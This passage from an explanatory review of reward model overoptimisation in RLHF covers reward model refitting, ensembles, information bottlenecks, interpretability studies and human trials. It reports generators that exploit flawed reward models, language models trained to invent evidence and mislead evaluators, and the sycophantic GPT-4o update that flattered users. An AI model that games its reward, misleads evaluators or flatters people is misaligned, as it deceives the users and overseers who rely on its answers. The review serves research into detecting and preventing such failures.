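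### What the weights contributed

The flattened weights are nearly equal, so they may have contributed little to these gains. One control run on summaries kept the original reward model and changed only the reference point of the KL penalty. Its win rate was 67.5%, compared with 59.6% for ordinary PPO. The full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three, so moving the reference point accounts for nearly all of the two-round gain and about two-thirds of the three-round gain. These are single runs, and win rates in the repeated experiment varied by two or three points between runs.

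Stronger weights didn't help either. In a separate two-round test, the win rate was 74.4% with the flattest weights, 72.2% with the exponent raised to 0.03, and 64.4% with ordinary PPO. At an exponent of 0.03, a pair that has become a million times less likely keeps only 66% of its weight.

The missing control is a reward model retrained with all comparisons weighted equally. A second training run on the same comparisons can produce a reward model with somewhat different mistakes, so a generator that has learned to exploit the first model's mistakes might no longer be rewarded for doing so. Retraining could therefore help even without a correction for distribution shift.

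In the control run, the generator improved with the original reward model when it could move further from its starting point, so that reward model was still a useful guide beyond where the penalty had held the generator. Much of ordinary PPO's shortfall in this experiment was an engineering limit caused by too tight a constraint. Lowering the penalty's strength also helped, but less than the full method.

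A toy experiment in the same paper gives cleaner support for reweighting. Each answer was a point on a plane, the true reward had many peaks, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units, too few to represent them all. Ackermann and colleagues used the raw weights. Ordinary PPO stalled, while three rounds of refitting brought the generator close to the best possible reward. Refitting worked around the network's limited capacity, as frequent refits can for a linear reward model. Large reward models may be much less limited in this way.

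### Labelling the generator's new answers

Fresh labels address the shift more directly. Wolf and colleagues ran a four-round experiment and found that pooling every round's comparisons worked best. They also ran versions in which the reward model always trained on the same number of comparisons. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the generator's KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance, even when the reward model trained on only the latest comparisons. The reward model's size and the amount of data were the same in both rounds, so the collapse came from which answers the labels covered.

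One version drew its fixed number of comparisons from all the rounds so far and did slightly better than training on the latest answers alone. If the 70-million-parameter reward model had been too simple to rank both old and new answers, mixing them should have made it worse at guiding the generator, as it did for the straight-line model in the theory section. Capacity still mattered somewhat, since a 160-million-parameter reward model gave better results throughout.

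In these versions, the generator was reset to its supervised starting point before each round. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the last tuned generator, it overoptimised in the second round and never recovered, with average gold reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth. By then it had lost most of its variety, so reward variance was probably too low for reinforcement learning to improve it much. With the same way of sampling comparisons, a generator that was reset each round improved steadily. Interpolating between each round's starting weights and its tuned weights helped on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

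Repairing a reward model can fail to repair the generator. An experimenter who continued training a damaged generator and saw no improvement could easily mistake this for evidence that fresh labels don't work.

### Updating both models together

Updating the reward model at every training step would keep it closest to the generator, but people can't label answers that quickly. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics, where a program can supply some of the labels. Its reward model takes a problem, a reference answer and the generator's solution as input. At each step, the reward model scores a group of solutions and the generator trains on the scores. The reward model then trains on a new pair of solutions for each problem, one correct and one incorrect.

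On a set of labelled solutions, 96% of those the checking program accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones, mostly because it couldn't find the final answer in unusual formats. Hong and colleagues therefore use it to choose correct solutions from the generator's own output. To get the incorrect solution, a second language model rewrites the correct one to end in a wrong answer, and the program confirms that the answer is wrong.

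They report that this reduced reward hacking and improved average accuracy by 0.54% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen generator. The gain is small, and it is in correctness rather than preference. The incorrect solutions are also artificial, so if the generator finds a new way to fool the reward model, the updates penalise that method only if it happens to appear in the rewritten solutions.

*CoRe* (2026) applies the same principle to video by continually refitting the reward model on the generator's current samples. Its premise is that a video generator tuned against a fixed reward model learns to exploit it, much as language models do.

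When the two models are trained jointly, they may drift together. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives the worse of two answers a 60% chance of being preferred. If the reward model also labels the pair, it marks the worse answer as the winner, and training on that label raises the 60% towards 100%. The generator then writes more answers of that kind, which supply more pairs with the same mistake. The reward model's loss falls throughout, so the training curves don't reveal the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the two models may settle into a new and better disguised form of reward hacking. It cites URPO, a system with self-generated rewards, as evidence that people's preferences must still come from outside.

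Ackermann and colleagues tested reward learning on policy, a method that Lang and colleagues proposed in 2024 and that relies on the generator for labels. The generator writes ten answers to a prompt, and a program groups those that imply one another. The reward model is then retrained on pairs in which an answer from the largest group beats one from another group, so agreement among the generator's answers is treated as a sign of quality. On summaries, the method scored 57.1% with Pythia 1B and 72.8% with Qwen, below ordinary PPO in both cases. Ackermann and colleagues had to write their own version of the method, but the result fits the warning, because retraining used the generator's own answers without adding information about which ones people prefer.

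Another approach leaves the reward model unchanged. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a separate language model reads the generator's output during training, focusing on answers that training is reinforcing, and writes rules describing any exploits it finds. A judge then checks new answers for these exploits, and the generator loses reward for using them. If a short list of rules were enough to stop the decline, the reward model would have only a few specific faults and would otherwise judge answers well. However, the judge and the rule-writer are also language models, and an exploit that neither recognises would go unpenalised.

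### Errors that several reward models share

Fresh labels correct reward model errors that the generator has already found. Ensembles are meant to keep the generator from finding such errors, by combining several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using reward models trained on the same data from the same pretrained starting point, differing only in random seed. Averaging the scores helped little. Using the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed, reduced overoptimisation under both best-of-N and PPO.

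Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?*, also from 2023, that reward model ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when the members differed only in their final training on preferences. Both kinds of ensemble beat a single reward model, but neither eliminated reward hacking, because some errors appeared in every member.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose each of k reward models has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

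ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k.

Averaging the scores of five reward models removes only 16% of the error variance if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, compared with 64% if the correlation is 0.2. Adding more models reduces only the error they don't share. Reward models built from the same pretrained model have many of the same features, so they tend to misjudge the same unusual answers. Pretraining them separately lowers the correlation, but not the part that comes from the preference data. If labellers usually preferred longer answers, every reward model can learn to overrate length, however it was pretrained.

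Taking the lowest score has the same weakness. If every member gives an undeserved extra point to answers formatted as lists, the lowest score includes that point too. Penalizing disagreement doesn't help either, because the members all make the same error.

Some of the failures that ensembles repair therefore come from limited data. When the comparisons don't determine how to score an unusual answer, the members make different errors, which cancel out or show up as disagreement. The remaining errors come from something the members share, such as biased comparisons or the same model form, so adding more members of the same kind won't help.

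Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds of training, an easy way to get variety. These models were trained on answers from different generators, so their errors should overlap less than those of models that differ only in seed. With 70-million-parameter models, neither averaging the scores nor averaging the weights into a single model did significantly better than using the latest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, using the average score or the lowest score improved results substantially and came close to the results of pooling all the comparisons. Combining small reward models apparently doesn't make up for what each fails to learn.

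### Limiting what the score can depend on

Information bottlenecks target a different kind of error, in which the reward model picks up incidental features of the training answers. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, insert a narrow stage between the language model and the score, and call the result InfoRM. The language model's output becomes a list of means and variances, the system draws random numbers with those means and variances, and a small network computes the score from the draws. Training minimises

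Bradley-Terry loss + β · (KL divergence of the draws from a standard normal distribution).

The second term penalizes information. A number with mean 0 and variance 1 for every answer carries no information about the answer, so its penalty is zero. If a number instead has mean 2 and variance 0.1 for some answer, the penalty is about 2.7 before multiplying by β. The reward model therefore keeps a feature only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

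This removes features that don't help predict the labels, but it may keep a feature that predicts them for the wrong reason. If longer answers won most of the comparisons, length is predictive enough to keep, and it takes little information to represent because it fits in a single number.

Miao and colleagues trained ordinary reward models and InfoRM on the same comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, then used the reward models to tune four generators with PPO. GPT-4 judged the answers against each other. The table shows InfoRM's lead, the percentage of these judgments it won minus the percentage it lost. "KL" marks the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty added during PPO.

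| Generator | Helpfulness: ordinary | Helpfulness: ordinary + KL | Helpfulness: averaged ensemble | Harmlessness: ordinary | Harmlessness: ordinary + KL | Harmlessness: averaged ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.6 | 54.5 | 33.9 | 56.0 | 6.5 | 42.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.9 | 61.4 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 4.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.7 | 47.4 | 12.8 | 63.8 | −8.1 | 29.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.4 | 51.0 | 16.0 | 62.7 | −2.2 | 41.0 |

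InfoRM outperformed every alternative on helpfulness, and the averaged ensemble came closest. It also had a large lead over the ordinary reward model on harmlessness, but that lead nearly disappeared when training with the ordinary model included a KL penalty, and InfoRM did slightly worse for two generators. The KL penalty therefore repaired most of the failure that InfoRM repaired on harmlessness prompts, without changing the reward model. Generators trained with InfoRM still got somewhat worse on those prompts late in training.

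To deal with that remaining decline, Miao and colleagues penalized answers that lie far from the starting generator's answers in the bottleneck's space. Their measure, the Mahalanobis distance, counts a deviation as large if the starting generator's answers vary little in that direction. Unlike a KL penalty, this penalty lets the wording change freely as long as the features behind the score stay in their usual range. With this addition, InfoRM led the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty by 7 to 27 points on harmlessness.

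On held-out comparisons similar to the training data, InfoRM and the ordinary reward model differed by less than half a point in seven of eight tests. On RewardBench, InfoRM led by 1.2 to 3.8 points. One could not have predicted from either difference how much better InfoRM's generators were. Because the number of comparisons was fixed and the bottleneck restricts what the model can express, the original failure can't have come from too little capacity. It looks like overfitting, which is an engineering limit, although more varied comparisons might also have fixed it. The evidence depends heavily on GPT-4, which both judged the win rates and identified the hacked answers, and which could share some of the reward model's biases.

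### Pretraining a reward model to tell generators apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, add a stage, which they call POLAR, between a reward model's ordinary pretraining on text and its training on human comparisons. They collect answers from a large pool of language models. The reward model reads a prompt and two answers, and learns to score the pair higher when both answers come from the same language model. This stage needs no human labels, so the amount of data is limited mainly by computing power.

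A second stage trains the reward model on what people prefer. Labellers rank three answers to a prompt, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst, using the best as a reference. During PPO, every prompt comes with a reference answer from a person or a strong language model. The generator earns more reward the closer its answer is to the reference in the respects the reward model has learned to weigh.

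PPO with the 7-billion-parameter version raised the average score over 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 64.5 to 70.5 for Qwen 2.5 32B. With the best conventional reward model in the comparison, which has 72 billion parameters, the averages rose to 49.6 and 67.2. But the conventional models had no reference answers during PPO, and the reference answer to a mathematics problem gives the correct result.

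Dou and colleagues separated these advantages by tuning the 8-billion-parameter InternLM3, which initially scored 56.5, with reward models trained on the same human rankings but without one or both of the additions.

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Human rankings only | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| With reference answers | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| With reference answers and pretraining | 62.6 | 63.2 |

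Pretraining added 3.2 points for the smaller reward model and 2.4 for the larger, more than reference answers added in either case. The smaller model with both pretraining and reference answers also beat the larger model with neither. The version without pretraining was competitive at predicting human preferences, so its weakness became clear only when a generator trained on it.

Every row used the same human rankings, so the rankings evidently contained a preference that the reward model could pass on once it had better features to express it. More rankings might also have supplied those features. The form of the score stayed the same. Each prompt has one reference during PPO, so each answer still gets a single number, and these scores still cannot represent a circular preference.

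To test whether the reference answers would have been enough without a reward model, Dou and colleagues trained generators to imitate them directly. The generators improved far more when PPO trained them on POLAR's scores of their own attempts than when they imitated the better reference answers. Imitation left InternLM3 at 56.4 and lowered Qwen 2.5 7B from 55.0 to 54.7, whereas PPO with POLAR raised them to 63.2 and 60.9. Qwen 2.5 32B gained 1.3 points from imitation and 6.0 from PPO.

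POLAR starts from an InternLM model, but it also improved generators from other families. Under PPO, the 7-billion-parameter version added 9.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.9 for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 6.7 for InternLM3. These results show no sign of the penalty that Malik and colleagues found when the reward model and the generator had different starting points. Scoring against a reference answer may help, because the score then depends less on whether an answer resembles those of the reward model's own family. Pretraining on many families' answers could have the same effect. The ablations used only an InternLM generator, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

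### Writing out the reasoning before scoring

An ordinary reward model scores an answer in one pass through the network. If the answer claims that 17 × 24 is 418, the added layer must detect the error from what the network has already computed. A reasoning reward model writes a critique before giving its score, and can use it to work out that the product is 408. Because each written step feeds into the next, the model can carry out longer checks than a network of the same size could in a single pass. Writing a critique could therefore relax a representational limit for preferences that depend on such checks, without any new comparisons.

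Writing a critique doesn't give a reward model knowledge of what people want, and Dou and colleagues object that language models' judgements carry over the models' own biases. A critique can also rationalise a verdict based on tone or length. Writing out a judgement doesn't prevent failure on its own, as the collapse of one generator in *R-Align* showed. Testing whether the reasoning helps would require an ablation like POLAR's. Two reward models would be trained from the same checkpoint on the same comparisons, with only one writing a critique before scoring, and each would be used to tune the same generator. Varying the prompts would make the test more informative, because if any advantage came from longer checks, it should be large for proofs and code and small for matters of taste.

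## Inspection: what reward models respond to

A reward model can undervalue a good quality in an answer for two different reasons. Its internal representation of the answer may not register the quality, or may register it but give it too little weight in the score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, builds every analysis on the calculation in the final layer,

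r = w · h + b,

where h is the representation of the prompt and answer, w the list of weights and b a constant. Suppose h has only two entries, one for whether the answer is correct and one for whether it is long, with w = (0.1, 0.5) and b = 0. A short correct answer, (1, 0), scores 0.1, and a long wrong one, (0, 1), scores 0.5. This reward model registers correctness perfectly and still ranks the wrong answer first. Swapping the two weights would correct the ranking. If h recorded only length, no choice of weights would help, although further training might still add the missing entry, because training changes h as well as w.

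### Scoring every possible word

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten public reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Nobody can score every answer of any length, but scoring every one-token answer is feasible because Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2 about 256,000.

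Two reward models from the same developer scored words quite differently. The one built on Gemma 2 gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and to words such as "felicity" and "wonder", while the one built on Llama 3.2 scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based one gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also scored some ordinary terms for minority groups extremely low. Christian and colleagues suspect that these terms appeared mainly in rejected answers in the safety data, though poor documentation of that data makes this hard to check. If they are right, the reward models learned a pattern that was present in the comparisons.

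The researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts, as a human benchmark. They had the reward models score about 7,500 items from the site, where visitors had made some 1.8 million comparisons between them. The reward models' rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.55 with one another, meaning that two models ordered about 78% of item pairs the same way on average. A reward model and the visitors agreed on about 65% of pairs (a correlation of 0.29). Five of the reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first.

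The 65% doesn't measure accuracy, because the site's visitors weren't a representative sample and saw pictures of the items. The disagreement among reward models is harder to dismiss, since all ten scored the same items for the same prompt. But preference datasets contain few one-word answers, so their comparisons may not have determined these scores. Exhaustive scoring shows how a reward model scores such answers, but not whether it lacks a concept or gives it the wrong weight.

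Christian and colleagues also searched for longer high-scoring answers by repeatedly swapping tokens. In the Gemma-based model, "LOVE" scored 4.56, and the same word between double asterisks (which mark bold type) scored 9.05. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to people preferring the version with asterisks about 99% of the time. Common English words tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers allowed for how positive or negative the words were, though not in every reward model. Christian and colleagues think the reward models may have inherited this tendency from the language models on which they were built.

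### Values inherited from the starting model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, followed up the difference between "love" and "freedom" using word lists that psychologists had compiled for two broad values, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals (success, ability, freedom), and communion covers relationships (love, family, friendship). Across 54 versions of the prompt, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed.

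The same difference appears in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma give these words before any reward-model training. In all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 chat model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 chat model (2 to 27 billion), Llama gave "Freedom" a higher probability relative to "Love" than Gemma did.

Public reward models also differ in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons, loss and settings for both. When they were trained on 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint. It narrowed as the Llama-based model raised its scores for words like "families" and the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice". The gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

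They then trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection. The source of the comparisons made little difference, but mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 of them. This points to a data limit, since the form of the model stayed the same. In the Skywork run, however, the gap stopped narrowing before the end of the first pass, so the remaining new comparisons had little effect. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, but their training method deliberately preserves the starting model's ability to generate text. It may also preserve that model's values, which would be an engineering limit rather than a data limit.

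The experiment shows that the same comparisons can leave a question of value open, and that the starting model then largely determines the answer. This might contribute to the lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found under PPO, but nobody has tested the connection. The experiment had no human ranking of these words, so it doesn't show that either ordering is wrong.

### The same answer in other words

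If a reward model has learned what people prefer, rewording both answers to a prompt shouldn't change which one scores higher. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed RewardBench's prompts and answers in 28 ways, each meant to preserve the meaning or at least the correct ranking. They tested seven reward models with a scoring layer and three that write out a judgement. The table shows ranking accuracy before and after six of the changes. Starting accuracy varies between rows because each change applies to a different part of the benchmark.

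| Change | Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | Skywork Critic 70B (written judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 83% → 68% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 83% → 63% | 92% → 59% |
| One word deleted from each text | 91% → 89% | 88% → 86% | 83% → 79% | 92% → 90% |
| Mathematics: answer formats swapped | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 91% → 71% | 97% → 83% |
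| Code: "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 80% → 60% | 99% → 99% |
| Code: "# bad" in the correct program, "# good" in the faulty one | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 80% → 39% | 99% → 42% |

Generators rarely write lookalike letters, so for most purposes they are an unfair test. Paraphrases are closer to the text a reward model is given in training, and they still lowered these four models' scores by 8 to 16 points. A language model wrote the paraphrases and the researchers checked them only on a small scale, so some of the drop may come from flawed paraphrases. An explicit reward model may depend less on particular tokens than an implicit one, as Razin and colleagues found, but wording clearly still affects its scores.

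The mathematics result arises because every correct solution in RewardBench puts its final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading, so a reward model can score well by recognising the format. After Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, the Llama-based Skywork model still ranked 73% of pairs correctly, so it did not rely on format alone.

The two code tests help show whether a reward model fails to detect a feature or detects it but gives other features more weight. With the same comment on both programs, the Llama-based model ranked as many pairs correctly as before, so whatever distinguished the correct program still affected the score. With contradictory comments, its accuracy fell to 22%, far below chance, because the comments outweighed that other evidence. The evidence may not be correctness, since the correct programs may also differ in style. A person might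 also reasonably mark down a program whose comments label every line as bad.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with an added penalty,

α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²,

where y′ is a paraphrase of the answer y and α sets the strength of the penalty. On ordinary chat, a standard reward model fell from 93.6% accuracy to 78.3% after the changes, and the penalised one fell from 90.5% to 82.6%. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples helped less (93.0% to 80.8%). The penalty used only paraphrases, yet it roughly halved the average loss of accuracy on the other kinds of change in chat. It needed no new human judgements, so part of the brittleness was an engineering limit. It didn't help everywhere, because on safety questions the standard model remained more accurate even after the changes.

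### Following a feature inside the model

Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder to look for features in the representation itself. This small network learns a list of directions, many more than there are numbers in the representation, and rebuilds each representation by adding together a few of them. Each direction is a candidate feature. Researchers can read the passages where it is most active to get an idea of what it stands for, then remove it and recalculate the score to see its effect.

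*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an online report, applies sparse autoencoders to a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The autoencoders found 32,000 features at each of six layers. To find the important ones, the author took the 2,000 pairs with the largest differences in score, estimated every feature's effect with a linear approximation, then removed the 300 most promising features one at a time.

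Feature 11612 was active when an answer said "I don't know". In one pair, removing it raised the preferred answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected answer's score unchanged, because the feature wasn't active there. On a prompt written so that "I don't know" was the intended answer, that answer scored −7.19, below a joke and an irrelevant sentence about Paris. Removing the feature raised the score of every answer in which it was active, but the feature accounted for only part of the gap, and punctuation accounted for some of the rest.

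A reader of the report traced the penalty to the training data. Among pairs in which only one answer contained "I don't know", that answer lost 230 times and won 165 times (a 58% loss rate). Those odds correspond to a Bradley-Terry difference of 0.33, but removing the feature changed the score by 1.23 in the report's example. The author chose that example from those with the largest effects, so the average penalty is probably smaller. The reward model also penalised web addresses, for which the count was 940 losses to 199 wins. It had apparently learned general rules from tendencies in the comparisons that were real but unreliable.

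It isn't known how much of the score these features explain. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, and removing four related features undid the increase for only some wordings. The author reports that the features didn't explain all the differences in reward, but gives no overall percentage. Some of the unexplained difference may come from errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction. It is trained to reconstruct the whole representation, and even a small error in the direction of w changes the score. *IR³* (2026) adds a training term that penalises errors in that direction. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score can be traced to a small number of features.

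Another reader asked whether this works better than the easier method of reading high-scoring answers, guessing what they share, and editing an answer to test the guess. The author replied that an edit often changes several things at once, such as length and final punctuation, and that features can isolate them.

### Present but underweighted

A language model already contains some of what a good reward model built from it needs. *SparseRM* (2025) identified the features in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B that best separated truthful from untruthful answers. Four of the top ten concerned whether a statement was correct, including one for untrue remarks. A reward model built on Gemma may therefore already be able to recognize false statements and need comparisons only to learn to penalize them.

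However, finding a feature doesn't show that the score depends on it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes this point about probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a representation. In the final layer, a feature with direction d and strength f adds f(w · d) to the score, where w is the weight vector that converts that layer into the score. If w · d is zero, the feature adds nothing, even if a probe can read it easily.

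Direct contributions to the score are also an unreliable guide to how much earlier parts of the network influence it. For about 695 RewardBench pairs, Nadaf calculated how much each part of two 8-billion-parameter reward models contributed directly to the score, then measured how much the score changed when he swapped that part's activity between the preferred and rejected answers. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. Later layers can amplify or cancel an earlier part's contribution, so removing a feature and rerunning the model gives better evidence of its influence.

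Failing to find a feature doesn't prove that it is absent. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment on language models in which three decoding methods all failed to read an answer from a representation that could still steer the output. This happened in 5 of the 72 combinations of task and model.

A more direct test is to freeze the representation and change only the final weights. *BiasReducer* (2026) reduces bias in reward models this way and was designed for models with a linear final layer. In the example of the short correct answer and the long wrong one, changing w from (0.1, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.1) would reverse the ranking and show that the model already represented correctness. If no choice of weights worked, correctness might be missing from h, or present in a form that a single layer can't extract. Retraining the whole model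 on comparisons in which correctness and length vary separately would then show whether it could learn to represent correctness in a usable form.

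## Human trials and deployed systems

In most of the experiments so far, another model judged the generator's answers, so a mistake that people share with the reward model could have gone unnoticed. When people judge the answers and researchers also know which answers are right, the reward model's error splits into two parts:

score − true quality = (score − human approval) + (human approval − true quality).

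The first part is large when a reward model predicts its raters badly. A generator trained on that model's scores will produce answers that people dislike. The second part comes from the raters' mistakes. Even a reward model that predicted its raters perfectly would reproduce those mistakes, and the generator would learn to write wrong answers that people approve of. More comparisons from the same raters, or a more flexible reward model, would not reduce this part.

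### A trial of misleading answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied wrong answers that win approval. (This is a different group from the one that compared reward models' accuracy with gold reward.) The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a generator built on Llama 2 7B answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

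They tuned the question-answering generator by PPO against two separate reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such questions, the other on 38,716 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had used a similar check, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

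Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer was produced before or after tuning. Each task used 250 questions. The last column of the table covers only questions that the generator got wrong both before and after tuning.

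| Reward used in tuning | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so the rise in approval mostly did not reflect better answers. In the first row, the evaluators became less accurate than chance. The question-answering generators had become better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong option. One program from a tuned generator passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

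The evaluators tried at least as hard after tuning as before. They used the full three minutes on questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the tuned programs. But three minutes is very little time for a passage that would take most people about fifteen minutes to read.

Wen and colleagues also tuned generators on true correctness, which improved correctness and raised evaluators' approval of wrong answers much less. The flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore caused most of the effect. Since approval rose along with the reward, the reward models appear to have passed on their raters' mistakes.

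### What the reward models could not see

That interpretation is doubtful for the question-answering task, because the reward models never received the passage. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models scored only the question, the two options and the argument. They could therefore reward an argument only for sounding plausible, not for choosing the option the passage supported. The generator saw a passage cut to about 480 tokens, which GPT-4o judged insufficient to settle the question in 86 to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the generator learned to choose the same option almost every time, whatever the question.

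They then repeated the Chatbot Arena setting with three changes. Both models received the whole passage, Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2, and the generator reasoned before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during tuning, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they removed most of the text again but kept the other two changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the generator couldn't improve, but something else must also have contributed to the original decline, perhaps the older language model or the prompts.

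This rerun covers one of the three settings and had no human evaluators. A generator that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming experiment, but they found that about a third of its problem descriptions had also been cut short. Programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to follow.

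Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original posting of the critique. They say that the flaws were part of the design, since real raters can't check long texts in limited time either, and that truncation is common among developers with less computing power. Chandna and colleagues object that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions these choices and presents its training as standard practice.

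The reply has some merit, because the evaluators couldn't read the whole passage either, though they could search it for a quotation and the reward models couldn't. The trial is still good evidence that a generator tuned on a poor reward can mislead careful people, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF does so. For questions about passages, the reward models' failure looks like an engineering limit, since a reward model trained on general preferences could train a generator to answer correctly once it received the text the answers depended on.

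### Labels that come too early

A second human trial separates the raters' mistakes from the reward model's more clearly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on judgements of whole conversations. A large language model played the customer and chose the better of two conversations. For one assistant, it chose immediately after the conversation. For the other, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television bought had the 8K resolution the customer needed.

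Two hundred people then shopped with one of the two assistants and rated it twice, before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable item. For a suitable item, it was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. Regret was the share of buyers who chose to return their purchase.

| Judgements used in training | Rating before outcome (of 5) | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret |
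|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

In one human trial, people were equally satisfied with two assistants until they learned what they had bought. Both assistants were trained with DPO, which uses no separate reward model, so the difference came from the labels. In simulations with a separate reward model and PPO, training on immediate judgements had a similar effect, with satisfaction rising while true utility fell. A reward model can therefore learn its labels well and still train a harmful generator. The human trial didn't include an untuned assistant, so it didn't measure how much of the harm was present before training.

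### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem in a product with hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, two days later, the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

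In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

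An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the main signal but two points higher on user ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, flattery loses 0.4 points overall (−0.8 + 0.4). If that weight falls to 60%, flattery gains 0.2 points (−0.6 + 0.8). Training then favours flattery, although neither signal has changed.

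Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a trial against the existing model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial than to the testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

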